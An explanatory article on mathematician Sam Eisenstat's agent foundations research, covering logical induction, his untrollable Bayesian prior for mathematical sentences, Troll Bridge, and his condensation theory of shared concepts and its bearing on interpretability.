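# Sam Eisenstat on why agent foundations matters for AI alignment

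## Agent foundations and Eisenstat's early work on uncertainty about mathematics

Sam Eisenstat is a mathematician who works on agent foundations, a small branch of AI alignment research. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, including systems that may eventually reason better than people. Researchers in agent foundations try to work out mathematically what agents, beliefs, goals and concepts are, hoping that exact answers will make alignment tractable. Eisenstat's early work concerns beliefs, particularly how a reasoner should treat mathematical statements it has not had time to check.

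Much of this research took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which has since closed its Agent Foundations team. According to MIRI's *Our Team* page, Nate Soares, the institute's president, was the main author of most of its agent foundations agenda, including a 2014 overview titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The agenda grew out of a worry that nobody could say precisely what it means for a machine to believe something, to want something, or to reason well about itself. The standard theories describe idealised agents that no machine can match. Probability theory assumes a reasoner that has already worked out every consequence of what it knows. Formal logic runs into paradox when a system reasons about its own reasoning. Decision theory depends on what would happen if an agent acted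 differently, which is hard to define when the agent is a computer program whose output is already fixed.

Modern AI systems do not work by proving theorems, which might seem to make research on logic irrelevant to them. One MIRI researcher addressed this objection in a reply to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that had summarised the institute's thinking. The researcher agreed that practical advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based", but expected any artificial general intelligence to face problems in which it must manage uncertainty while being able to deduce only a little of what follows from what it knows. On this view, logic is a convenient setting for studying a difficulty that every capable reasoner, including humans, will have.

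Those are the institute's reasons, and Eisenstat's may differ. He studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo, where he did research in mathematical logic, and then worked at Google on the automatic construction of deep learning models. MIRI (2017) announced on March 31 that it had hired him and that he would start in the first two weeks of April. The announcement mentions his particular interest in "analogies between current theories of logical uncertainty and Bayesian reasoning", and MIRI's *Sam Eisenstat* biography still describes his work in nearly the same words. Neither description explains why he thought this work would help with AI.

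### Logical uncertainty and logical induction

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth or falsity follows from logic but which nobody has worked out. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. The digit is fixed, and observing the outside world can't help determine it, but more thinking could. A sensible person with no way of computing the digit would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%.

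Ordinary probability theory rules out this sensible answer. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect Bayesian (a reasoner who follows the laws of probability exactly) must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this argument to show why a reasoner with limited time needs another standard, and propose one borrowed from markets.

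In an imaginary market, every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. A slow theorem prover publishes new theorems day by day. Traders, which are computer programs that run in polynomial time, watch the prices and place bets. Polynomial time means roughly that a program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed.

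Before the theorem prover has settled every sentence, a trader's holdings have a value under each way of marking sentences true or false that does not contradict the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all those possibilities and all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. A logical inductor is any procedure that assigns changing probabilities to mathematical sentences and meets this criterion.

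The distant digits of pi illustrate the criterion. Suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 8 cents for larger and larger n. A trader could keep buying these shares, capping its losses by never holding more than one share's worth of unsettled claims. About one claim in ten would pay a dollar, for an average gain of 2 cents a share, and over time the gains would grow without limit. The criterion rules that out, so the price has to approach 10 cents, provided that the digits look random to every efficient method. A trader can also profit without understanding the sentences it bets on. If the shares for a sentence and for its negation together cost less than a dollar, buying both makes a profit whichever is true.

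Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion and derived many good properties from it. The probabilities become fully consistent in the limit. The algorithm also learns to recognise a pattern among theorems, often long before the prover reaches them, as long as an efficient program can generate the pattern. It also forms accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, a task on which earlier attempts had run into paradox. One example is a sentence asserting that its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy whenever the price was under 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the size of each trade to vary continuously with the price, which guarantees that a stable price exists. Logical inductors also come to trust their future beliefs over their present ones in most cases. In *Understanding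 Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) examine a related question, the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time.

Logical induction also has many limitations. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that their inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds", so nobody can calculate in advance when the good behaviour will begin. The algorithm cannot direct its effort towards a chosen question. It finds new theories only by brute force, trying every efficient way of detecting patterns. It is also not guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, later addressed the related problem of how to choose rationally without having done every relevant computation.

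Garrabrant and colleagues never intended their algorithm for practical use. They hoped that engineers could build reliable systems more easily by relating their approximations to an ideal method known to behave well, much as some practical machine learning methods approximate Bayesian inference. The hope is reasonable and has precedents, but in 2016 it was untested, as they acknowledged about practical methods inspired by logical induction.

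### Eisenstat's part in this work

Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor wrote *Logical Induction*. They thank Eisenstat and twelve other people for comments and discussions. His own contributions came before and after the paper.

Before that, he and Benson-Tilsen had worked on beliefs about one's own beliefs. Paul Christiano, another researcher on these problems, had shown that a consistent assignment of probabilities to mathematical sentences can be accurate about itself if the language contains a special symbol for that assignment. He asked whether the symbol was necessary. Benson-Tilsen (2015), in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, presents joint results with Eisenstat showing that it is not. An explicit formula can define such an assignment, and a computer could calculate it with access to an oracle for the halting problem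 (a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will ever stop). The method makes so little of the assignment's behaviour provable in the underlying mathematical theory that the theory cannot prove anything that would conflict with it. Benson-Tilsen called the method "technical and not fundamental", and noted a drawback, since an agent would want to be able to prove useful things about its own beliefs.

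After the paper, Eisenstat asked whether a weighted average of two logical inductors' probabilities is always a logical inductor too. Garrabrant showed in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* that it is not always one. Eisenstat also used logical inductors in a proposal called asymptotic decision theory, although *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes basic questions about its performance as unsettled.

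His best-known result in decision theory is probably Troll Bridge, a problem in which a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski (2019) credits Eisenstat with the results. They show that some agents that respect logical proof become certain that the bridge would blow up if they crossed, so they refuse to cross even when they could gain ten units and lose only a millionth of one.

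### The untrollable mathematician

Logical inductors are not quite Bayesian. A Bayesian starts with a set of probabilities, called a prior, and changes them only by conditioning on what it learns, which means discarding the possibilities that the new information excludes and rescaling the rest. Abram Demski, a colleague of Eisenstat's at MIRI, had found a problem with handling mathematics this way. Someone who chooses which proofs to show a Bayesian can move its probabilities up and down at will, without ever telling it anything false (Demski 2016, *All Mathematicians are Trollable*).

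The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, concerns a reasoner whose probabilities a computer can calculate, which respects elementary logic and gives no theorem a probability of zero. For any sentence A about which the reasoner is unsure, there must be some theorem B that it considers at most 50% likely if A is true. Otherwise, assuming A, the reasoner would give every provable sentence a probability above one half and every disprovable sentence a probability below it. A computer could then use these probabilities to separate the provable sentences from the disprovable ones, which logicians have proved no algorithm can do.

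The troll then shows the reasoner a proof of "A implies B", which is true because B is a theorem. The reasoner discards the cases in which A is true and B is false, which make up at least half of the probability it had given to A, and keeps all the cases in which A is false. The odds on A therefore fall by at least half. The troll can repeat this with other theorems, and ten rounds are enough to take A from even odds to less than one chance in a thousand. The troll can also push the odds back up by doing the same with the negation of A.

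Something like this happens to people. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption in mathematics, implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. A person who learns of this result, the Banach-Tarski paradox, may come to doubt the axiom. Demski was concerned less with a malicious outsider than with a reasoner that chooses for itself which proofs to look at, since an unlucky choice might mislead it in the same way.

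Eisenstat found a prior that avoids the problem. Demski (2018) explained it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, based largely on Eisenstat's notes, and that March turned the explanation into a hand-drawn presentation, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*. The construction starts with a fixed probability distribution μ that gives every sentence positive weight. It draws sentences at random from μ, one at a time and without end, discarding any that contradicts the sentences already drawn. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears in the resulting sequence.

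The consistency check here is deliberately weak. It catches only contradictions that Boolean reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" can expose, such as "A and B" alongside "not A". No computer can reliably detect every contradiction in a set of mathematical claims, but a computer can always complete this weaker check, so it can calculate the prior's probabilities to any desired accuracy in finite time.

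Up to this point the recipe is a variant of one Demski had devised years earlier. Eisenstat's idea was to treat the random sequence as the order in which nature reveals truths to the reasoner. When a proof of "A implies B" arrives, the reasoner conditions on that sentence having come next in the sequence, not just on its being true, and then expects the following sentence to be another draw from μ.

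This change bounds the manipulation. As long as the sentences revealed so far leave A open, the chance that A is drawn next is at least μ(A), because throwing back contradictory sentences can only raise the chances of those that remain. The probability of A can therefore never fall below μ(A) and, by the same reasoning applied to its negation, can never rise above 1 − μ(not A). If μ gives A and its negation a weight of 1% each, the reasoner's belief in A stays between 1% and 99% until A is settled, whatever the troll reveals and in whatever order.

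Demski argued that the belief eventually settles, which the bound alone does not guarantee. Eisenstat, who at first did not follow the argument, posted a more careful proof of the central step in the comments. Take a sentence ψ that the revealed theorems never settle, and a small margin of error ε. Choose a finite set of sentences, including ψ, whose total weight under μ is more than 1 − μ(ψ)·ε/2. For a ψ with a weight of 1% and a margin of 10%, the set must carry more than 99.95% of the total. Repeated draws from μ will then produce ψ before anything outside the set with a probability of at least 1/(1 + ε/2), or about 95% in this example. Since the set is finite, the troll eventually runs out of new logical relations among its members to reveal. Later theorems can affect ψ only through sentences outside the set, which will probably be drawn after ψ, so the belief moves by less than ε from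 then on. The probabilities therefore converge, and their limits depend on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order.

This protection is limited in practice. One reader of the illustrated version pointed out that the weights in μ must add up to 1, so fewer than a hundred sentences can have a weight above 1%. For all the others, the bound allows swings across almost the whole range. Convergence means that the swings eventually die out, but it puts no useful limit on their size before then. Another commenter called the method "a bit cheaty" because the reasoner assumes that nature draws sentences from a fixed distribution and never revises that assumption. It goes on expecting random draws even when a troll is obviously revealing only evidence against A.

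Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, nevertheless called the prior "a rather fundamental advance" and tried to extend it so that the reasoner could learn regularities beyond Boolean consistency. Appel also noticed that the original reasoner, because it always respects Boolean logic, can never be unsure about a very long Boolean formula. This is odd, since checking such a formula can take an impractical amount of time and real reasoners are unsure about them. Demski still regarded logical induction as the "gold standard". Eisenstat had shown that Demski's impossibility result did not rule out every Bayesian treatment of mathematics, which fits the interest in Bayesian analogies that MIRI reported when it hired him.

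Logical inductors and Eisenstat's prior both assume that a language is given and that the reasoner only has to assign probabilities to its sentences. Neither explains why a mind would divide the world into one set of concepts rather than another. Eisenstat has since worked on that question with a theory called condensation, which relies on latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that a reasoner doesn't observe directly but posits to explain the quantities it does observe. For example, five thermometers in a garden give readings that rise and fall together through the day. The air temperature is not one of the readings, but positing it explains most of what they have in common.

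## The reasons Eisenstat gives for wanting a theory of concepts

Eisenstat has given brief reasons why agent foundations matters in forum comments from 2017 and in the abstract of a talk from September 2026, but he appears not to have explained them at length in an interview or essay. Colleagues, mainly Demski, have written more than he has about what his work might be useful for.

The 2017 comments concern agents that use logical inductors to make decisions. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that can take 5 or 10 units of reward and ought to take 10. It estimates the value of each choice from the prices in the inductor's market. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that if the agent takes the 10, it will be worth nothing. The agent follows the prices and takes 5. The bets applied only if the agent took 10,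 so they are void, and the trader can place them again next time at no loss. The agent may keep taking 5 forever.

A reader asked whether such a rich trader represented the fundamental difficulty. Eisenstat replied that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, which pushes researchers towards something like worst-case analysis. He thought the problems they find this way would probably correspond to "real problems in superintelligent agents", though he called this a difficult question. In another comment, he said that an agent often lacks the computing power to prove what each of its actions would lead to, and that he wanted the approach to let it generalise from experience instead.

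On this view, studying idealised reasoners can reveal failures before anyone builds a system powerful enough to have them. Eisenstat only hinted at an argument for this, by mentioning the "malignancy of the universal prior". The universal prior is a theoretical method of prediction that weighs every computable explanation of its data, and some researchers worry that a few of those explanations would contain agents trying to skew the predictions.

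### From logical uncertainty to concepts

Eisenstat does not seem to have explained publicly why he turned from logical uncertainty to concepts, and MIRI's biography of him does not mention the newer work. Any explanation therefore has to be inferred from the work, which suggests two connections.

Eisenstat's work on concepts is connected to logical induction in two ways. First, logical induction takes its language as given, so it is little help to an engineer studying an AI system whose internal states aren't labelled with sentences. Before asking how confident the system is that a bridge will hold, the engineer has to find out whether anything inside it represents the bridge. Second, the methods are similar. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote down a condition that a good reasoner should meet, then proved what all reasoners meeting it have in common. Eisenstat does much the same for ways of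 dividing the world into concepts.

He set out the theory in a 2025 paper for ODYSSEY, a conference held in Berkeley that August. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel (2025) describes the associated journal as one for AI alignment research, meant to bridge academia and the Alignment Forum, an online forum for the field. The choice of venue suggests that Eisenstat still sees his work as contributing to alignment, although it does not show how he thinks it would help.

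### The argument of the 2026 talk

A year later Eisenstat presented the work to a different audience at *Foundations of Interpretability*, a workshop held by IPAM, a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks and how to explain it in human terms. The organisers, who included the mathematician Terence Tao and Been Kim of Google DeepMind, wanted to bring mathematicians and physicists together with machine learning researchers. They wanted firmer foundations because researchers had learned that even an untrained network can produce explanations that look compelling but are uninformative.

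In the abstract of *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) observes that people can learn language from each other, and that different neural networks learn representations that match each other and human concepts "at least to some degree". He says these observations have so far been empirical, and he would like a theory of what about the world and our representations makes this possible. He proposes to build one from latent variables and information theory.

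Making this a case for alignment research requires the further claim that such a theory would help people understand AI systems and make them safe. Eisenstat's abstract does not include that claim, but Demski has argued for much of it, with reservations.

### How far minds and networks share concepts

A language would be very hard to learn from people whose concepts were unrelated to the learner's. A child who hears "dog" a few times could take it to mean any animal with four legs, or the tail, or anything brown and moving. Yet children soon use the word much as adults do, so they must already favour roughly the same candidate meanings. This is good evidence that humans share concepts, but weaker evidence about minds in general, because humans also have similar brains, bodies and surroundings.

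Neural networks have none of these in common with people, so any match is more telling. The best-known version of the claim about networks is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, which proposes that capable AI systems converge on a shared model of reality. One common way to test for convergence is to give two networks the same inputs and check whether they treat the same ones as similar. If both represent a photograph of a cat as closer to a photograph of a lion than to a photograph of a lorry, they agree on that comparison, even if their internal layouts have nothing in common. But this test compares only the overall arrangement, so two networks could agree on every comparison without containing the same separate concepts, much as two maps can show the same coastline with different borders.

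There is also evidence against convergence. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in a list of open research problems that training runs with identical architectures can arrive at qualitatively different solutions. Some networks memorise their data while others generalise, and some develop a modular internal structure while others remain entangled. Further evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. If networks contained one natural set of concepts, autoencoders of different sizes should find the same features, but according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, they find different ones that capture different aspects of what the network represents.

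The tools may be at fault, though. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, compared two methods for extracting concepts from the language model GPT-2 small. The prompts contained five random words followed by a repeat of the first, and the model was supposed to continue with the second, which it did 75% of the time. To succeed, it had to identify which of 50 possible words had been repeated. Kirchner allowed each method four yes-or-no features to represent that word. One method, a sparse autoencoder, used each feature for a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", so each was inactive on about 98% of the inputs. The other, principal component analysis, is an older statistical method that looks for the directions in which data vary most. It produced four broad groupings that each covered about 20% of the words. These groupings gave some information about every word, and they did better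 on a score that Kirchner took from Eisenstat's theory.

The two methods gave different lists of concepts for the same network on the same task, although the network was tracking only one thing. On the openings of children's stories, the sparse autoencoder did better, picking out the phrase "once upon a time there was a" as a single feature. Kirchner concluded that each method does well when its assumptions suit the concepts in the data. He did not test whether two good sets of concepts agree, as Eisenstat's theory predicts, but he suggested a simple way to do so by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing what they find.

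These findings are consistent with Eisenstat's claim, since he asserts only partial agreement, which is roughly what researchers have found. But the mixed record makes it harder for his theory to succeed, because a good explanation of why networks agree should also predict where they won't.

### Whether the missing theory can come from information theory

In *A summary of condensation*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) describe the question behind the theory as when concepts can be "more objective". Many ways of dividing a model of the world into parts are arbitrary and depend on how somebody happened to build it, but others seem much less arbitrary. If measurements fall into four tight clusters, almost anyone who studies them will want a concept for the centre of each cluster. There is no general statement of the conditions that separate the two cases.

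Eisenstat is not the only person trying to develop a theory of concepts. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) proved that a learner can identify hidden concepts by comparing classes of things, provided that the classes are diverse enough. Their result does not assume a particular type of concept or a particular way that concepts generate data, and weaker guarantees remain when the conditions hold only in places. Two learners that both recover the true concepts must agree with each other, so the result is also relevant to why learners agree. Some theory therefore exists, but none has yet become the accepted explanation of why networks match each other and people.

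The choice of information theory also needs defending. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) calls the theory "largely agnostic" about how concepts are organised internally. Information theory can measure how much information a representation keeps, but does not specify how concepts relate to each other or how a mind combines them in reasoning.

In *Condensation*, a review of Eisenstat's theory, Demski (2025) made a similar complaint about classical information theory and presented Eisenstat's work as a response. His example is Alice, who keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder. If she only wants to save ink, the best code compresses the whole diary together, so she must decode all of it to read any of it. But Alice may want to look up one particular visit. To answer specific questions without decoding the whole diary, she has a reason to sort her information into meaningful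 parts and to store what several answers share in one place. Eisenstat accordingly distinguishes latent variables by which of the given variables they contribute to.

That deals with part of the objection. It organises concepts by recording which questions each one helps to answer, using only quantities that information theory already provides. It does not explain how people combine "red" and "house" into a thought about a red house, or how they understand a sentence they have never heard before. A full theory of concepts would have to explain both.

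### What a theory of concepts could do for alignment

Demski saw two ways the theory might make AI systems easier to understand. Researchers could look for the latent variables that best organise a trained network's internal activity. They could also design new kinds of machine learning model that store information in this organised way from the start. A commenter on the review suggested a more immediate use in AI memory systems, many of which already keep documents in a database under tags or summaries.

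Another sceptical reader raised some standard worries about interpretability. Different AIs may have no data structures in common, people may be unable to prove anything useful about the structures they do have, and a system that its designers force to be interpretable may lose out to one that is not. A commenter replied that Eisenstat's theorem is some evidence for common structures and supplies a framework for proving things about them. On competitiveness, the commenter said that interpretability in this theory "comes from a kind of usefulness". If storing information in separate, meaningful parts makes questions easier for a system to answer, then being organised in a way people can follow also helps the system work, and its designers would not have to give up performance to get it.

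Demski was cautious about whether real systems work like this. The theory counts only the resources needed to retrieve information, not those needed to compute with it. A neural network has a limited amount of computation for each answer, so it may well end up with a messy representation that is quick to use rather than a tidy one that is slow. The theory also assumes that a system asked several questions at once retrieves everything relevant to any of them, and Demski doubted that this is a natural model of thinking.

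Even a complete theory of concepts would solve only part of alignment. If people and an AI system shared a concept of harm, people could look for it inside the system and refer to it when they specify what the system should avoid. But the theory would not motivate the system to avoid harm. The case for Eisenstat's research is best understood as the value of being able to say what a system is thinking about, which would be useful for many approaches to alignment and may be necessary for some.

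### The disagreement with Wentworth

Eisenstat's goals are close to those of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has worked on the same question for years. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to what they observe but each explain it with their own latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell ask what Alice would have to know about her latent variable to be certain that Bob's determines it, whatever Bob's is.

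Her variable should be "natural", meaning that it accounts for everything the observations have in common and she can work it out from any one of them. The air temperature in the earlier garden thermometer example comes close, provided that each thermometer is accurate enough to reveal it on its own. If Bob's variable, whatever it is, also accounts for everything the readings have in common, then the readings are independent of each other once he knows its value. Yet each reading still reveals the temperature, and independent readings could not always agree about the temperature unless Bob's variable already determined it. His variable must therefore contain the temperature, even if he has never thought of it by that name.

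According to Demski, Eisenstat finds this approach too objective because it suggests to him that there is a universally correct way to represent things. He wants to find what different minds have in common without assuming that any one description is right. Demski added that the mathematics of condensation does not reflect this reservation. It gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latent variables, apart from relabelling, and Eisenstat used the word "objectivity" in the title of his talk.

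The choice of given variables leaves some room for his reservation. Demski reports that Eisenstat avoided calling them "observable" in the paper because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Two minds that care about different questions could start from different given variables and end up with different concepts, each correct for its own purposes. But this hardly separates him from Wentworth and Lorell, whose argument also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on what they observe.

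His interest in looser kinds of agreement fits the reservation better. Suppose two people summarise a long random walk, a path that goes up or down by chance at every step, by noting its height at a few moments. They will probably choose different moments, and neither choice is the right one. Still, a few of one person's notes are usually enough to estimate any one of the other's well. Eisenstat would like his theory to cover such cases, where two descriptions do not match concept for concept but each can be translated into the other.

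## Condensation: what Eisenstat has proved about shared concepts

Eisenstat's 2025 paper gives conditions under which two people who organise the same information differently can always translate between their versions. In *Condensation*, Demski explains the theory by imagining an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks answer them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk hears all of a guest's questions, then fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to minimise the amount of text fetched.

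In the theory's terms, the answers are the given variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and a notebook's tags are its contribution set. The notebooks tagged with a question must together contain enough to answer it. Some notebooks have several tags because they hold material that several answers share. Demski's example is a notebook on differential equations, which a clerk needs for questions about either fluid mechanics or population dynamics. Copying the equations into the notebooks on those two subjects would do no harm when a guest asked about only one of them, but the clerk would carry the same material twice when a guest asked about both.

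### Measuring the cost of an answer

Eisenstat measures text by its entropy. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, and the entropy of a random variable, written H, is the average information its outcomes carry. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands on one known side 90% of the time, a flip has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to predict. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that no code can record a variable in fewer bits on average than its entropy. A clerk must therefore fetch, on average, at least as many bits as the entropy of a guest's answers.

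The simple score adds up the entropies of all the latent variables that contribute to any of the given variables being asked about. This can overstate how much information the latent variables hold together, since one may help predict another. Suppose a coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, but nobody knows whether that side is heads or tails. The given variables are 100 flips. One latent variable records the favoured side and contributes to all the flips, while 100 others each record a single flip. Each flip has an entropy of 1 bit when the favoured side is unknown, so the simple score for all the flips is 101 bits. The conditioned score instead uses the entropy of each latent variable given the ones above it, which are those that contribute to everything it contributes to and more. Given the favoured side, each flip has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the conditioned score is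 about 48 bits, almost exactly the entropy of the 100 flips.

A perfect condensation is a set of latent variables whose conditioned score for every group of questions equals the entropy of the answers to that group. For example, take three independent fair coin flips, A, B and C, and two questions. The answer to the first, X1, consists of A and B, and the answer to the second, X2, consists of A and C.

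| Arrangement | Bits for X1 | Bits for X2 | Bits for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (the minimum) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A in a shared notebook, B and C in their own | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| One notebook per question | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Everything in one notebook | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The shared notebook makes the condensation perfect. With one notebook per question, the clerk fetches A twice for a guest who asks both questions, although a reader of Demski's review commented that this arrangement is always "perfect". Putting everything in one notebook, like Alice's fully compressed diary, gives the smallest total but requires 3 bits even for a single answer.

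Gillen and Chiang compared similar ways of modelling 36 points on a plane. The points formed four clusters of roughly the same shape, paired into two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones, as a language model predicts words, scores perfectly when asked for an initial run of points. It scores very badly when asked only for the last point, because that prediction depends on all the earlier ones. A model that generates all the points from one list of hidden numbers does well only when asked for all of them. A model with separate latent variables for the shared shape, the centre of each group and the centre of each cluster did well on most questions.

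### When no perfect condensation exists

Some given variables have no perfect condensation. Suppose the three answers are two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Any two answers determine the third, so all three together have an entropy of 2 bits.

A notebook with a single tag would have to be empty, since the other two answers already contain everything. If a guest asks only for the third answer, which has an entropy of 1 bit, the clerk must leave the other 1 bit on the shelf, and it can only be in the notebook tagged with just the first two questions. The same is true of the other pairs, so the three notebooks with two tags hold 3 bits between them. The total is only 2 bits, so the notebook tagged with all three questions would have to contain minus one bit.

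Without a perfect condensation, the best arrangement depends on what guests tend to ask. With three separate notebooks, a guest reads 1 bit for one answer and 3 for all three, while a single notebook containing the two original bits requires reading 2 every time. A perfect condensation is the best possible arrangement for every group of questions at once, so it doesn't matter how often guests ask each question.

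Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when every latent variable meets two conditions. First, any single given variable that the latent variable contributes to must determine it. Second, once the latent variables above it are known, it must share no information with any others except those below it. The biased coin fails the first condition, because a single flip gives some evidence of which side the coin favours but doesn't settle it. Retrieving one flip takes 1.47 bits, although the flip's entropy is 1 bit.

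### The objectivity theorem

Alice and Bob can have different notebooks even if both have perfect condensations of the same given variables. In the example with three coin flips, Alice might record B in the notebook tagged only with X1, while Bob records whether A and B match. Bob's clerk also fetches A, so the clerk can work out B without fetching more information than Alice's clerk would. But Bob's notebook alone gives no information about B. Eisenstat therefore compares combinations, each made up of a latent variable and everything above it. He proved that in perfect condensations, Alice's and Bob's combinations for any contribution set exactly determine each other.

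The objectivity theorem, Theorem 6.8 in his paper, extends this to imperfect condensations. Let L be one of Alice's latent variables, and let S and T be two groups of given variables. Let M_S stand for all of Bob's latent variables that contribute to anything in S, M_T for those that contribute to anything in T, and M for those on both lists. With two groups, the argument gives this bound:

H(L | M) ≤ H(L | S) + H(L | T) + I(M_S ; M_T | M)

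The left side is the uncertainty about L that remains for someone who knows only M. The first two terms on the right are the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows only the answers in S, or only those in T. The last term is the information that M_S and M_T share beyond what M accounts for.

The reasoning is much the same as in the garden thermometer example. M_S contains the answers in S, so if S reveals L, M_S does too. Likewise, M_T reveals L if T does. M_S and M_T then have L in common, so if M contains everything they have in common, it contains L. The terms on the right allow for any failure of these assumptions. Using more groups narrows M further, but each extra group adds one term for uncertainty about L and another for shared information.

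These terms are small when the scores are good. A researcher on the Iliad fellowship showed that the excess of the conditioned score over the entropy consists of the uncertainty about the fetched latent variables that remains once the answers are known, plus any dependence among those variables that the ones above them do not explain. If Alice's and Bob's scores are always within 0.1 bits of the entropy, and L contributes to something in both S and T, then someone who knows M has at most 0.3 bits of uncertainty about L.

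The bound can become very weak when a latent variable contributes to many given variables. If L contributes to 100 of them and each is its own group, the same scores only limit the remaining uncertainty to at most 19.9 bits, which may be more than L contains.

### Almost perfect condensation

In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a looser standard, almost perfect condensation, that makes better use of the theorem. One of its three conditions, the size condition, limits the number of latent variables. Another, the reconstruction condition, sets a number k. Any group of more than k of the given variables that a latent variable contributes to must nearly determine that latent variable. For the biased coin, one flip doesn't have to reveal the favoured side as long as a few dozen do.

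The Markov condition requires two collections of latent variables to be nearly independent given the variables they share. The condition applies when each collection includes everything above any of its members.

These conditions limit how large the objectivity bound can get. To remove one of Bob's latent variables from M, it is enough to use the group of all given variables that this latent variable does not contribute to. That group still nearly determines L if it contains more than k of the given variables that L contributes to. The number of groups needed therefore depends on how many latent variables Bob has, not on how many given variables there are.

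The results are strongest when the latent variables are also well separated, meaning that of any two that each contribute to more than one given variable, at least one contributes to many given variables that the other does not. If Alice's and Bob's condensations are both almost perfect and well separated, their latent variables should match one to one, with each approximately determining its partner. If only Alice's is well separated, Bob's latent variables fall into sets that match hers one to one. If neither is, each of Alice's latent variables is still determined by a small set of Bob's, and vice versa.

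Eisenstat wrote that he could prove theorems of this kind, but he described them informally and gave no proofs. Another researcher proved two specific cases in a version of the theory based on computer programs, and suspected that one-to-one matching might need an extra assumption, such as that every latent variable is necessary.

Eisenstat's example uses dice with unknown biases. Each given variable is the sum of two rolls, one from each of two dice, and each die contributes to many sums. The biases are latent variables, and other latent variables record the details of individual rolls. It takes many sums to infer a die's bias. These latent variables form an almost perfect condensation if there are many more sums than dice and no two dice contribute to nearly the same sums.

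Eisenstat considers this example artificial and would like more natural ones. Pictures are one difficult case. One latent variable might describe the rough position and shape of a tree, and another the shape of a branch. The two variables separate cleanly if the branch is small enough that a viewer can make out the tree without it, but not if the branch is a large part of the tree. Counting given variables can also mislead, since 50 neighbouring points in a picture reveal less about a large shape than 50 scattered ones. Eisenstat has suggested a version of the reconstruction condition that accounts for how the points are spread out, but he does not know whether it has good examples.

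The random walk from the comparison with Wentworth raises a similar problem. Each person might record the walk's height at one moment, then at a moment on either side of that, and so on down to single steps. Once a height is known, the path before it is independent of the path after it, so the Markov condition holds exactly whichever moments they choose. But if two people choose different moments, they have no matching pairs of latent variables, and Eisenstat has asked whether any result stronger than few-to-one translation is possible.

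He has also asked whether the same analysis extends to the Ising model, a grid of magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. Near a critical temperature, regions of aligned magnets form at every scale, with smaller regions inside larger ones. Physicists summarise such systems by averaging over blocks, and Eisenstat wants to know how two different ways of doing this are related. Many systems have structure at every scale, so these cases are an important test of how widely the theory applies.

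### The relationship with natural latents

In the example with three coin flips, A is a natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, since each answer reveals it and the answers are independent once A is known. B and C aren't natural latents because each concerns only one answer, but condensation describes all three.

Gillen and Chiang showed how to convert between natural latents and condensations. To turn a natural latent into a condensation, they put the latent in a notebook tagged with every question and give each answer its own notebook. The errors from the natural latent's two conditions add up, so the condensation's score may be off by twice as much. To go the other way, they take a good condensation, choose any group of the given variables and collect every latent variable that contributes to more than one of them. The result is a weaker kind of natural latent, which someone can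 recover from all but one of the chosen variables but may not be able to recover from just one. It is a full natural latent if the chosen variables share almost nothing beyond what all of them have in common.

Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents must determine each other is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's result for perfect condensations. Eisenstat adds a way to compare concepts at several levels, such as a cluster within a group of clusters.

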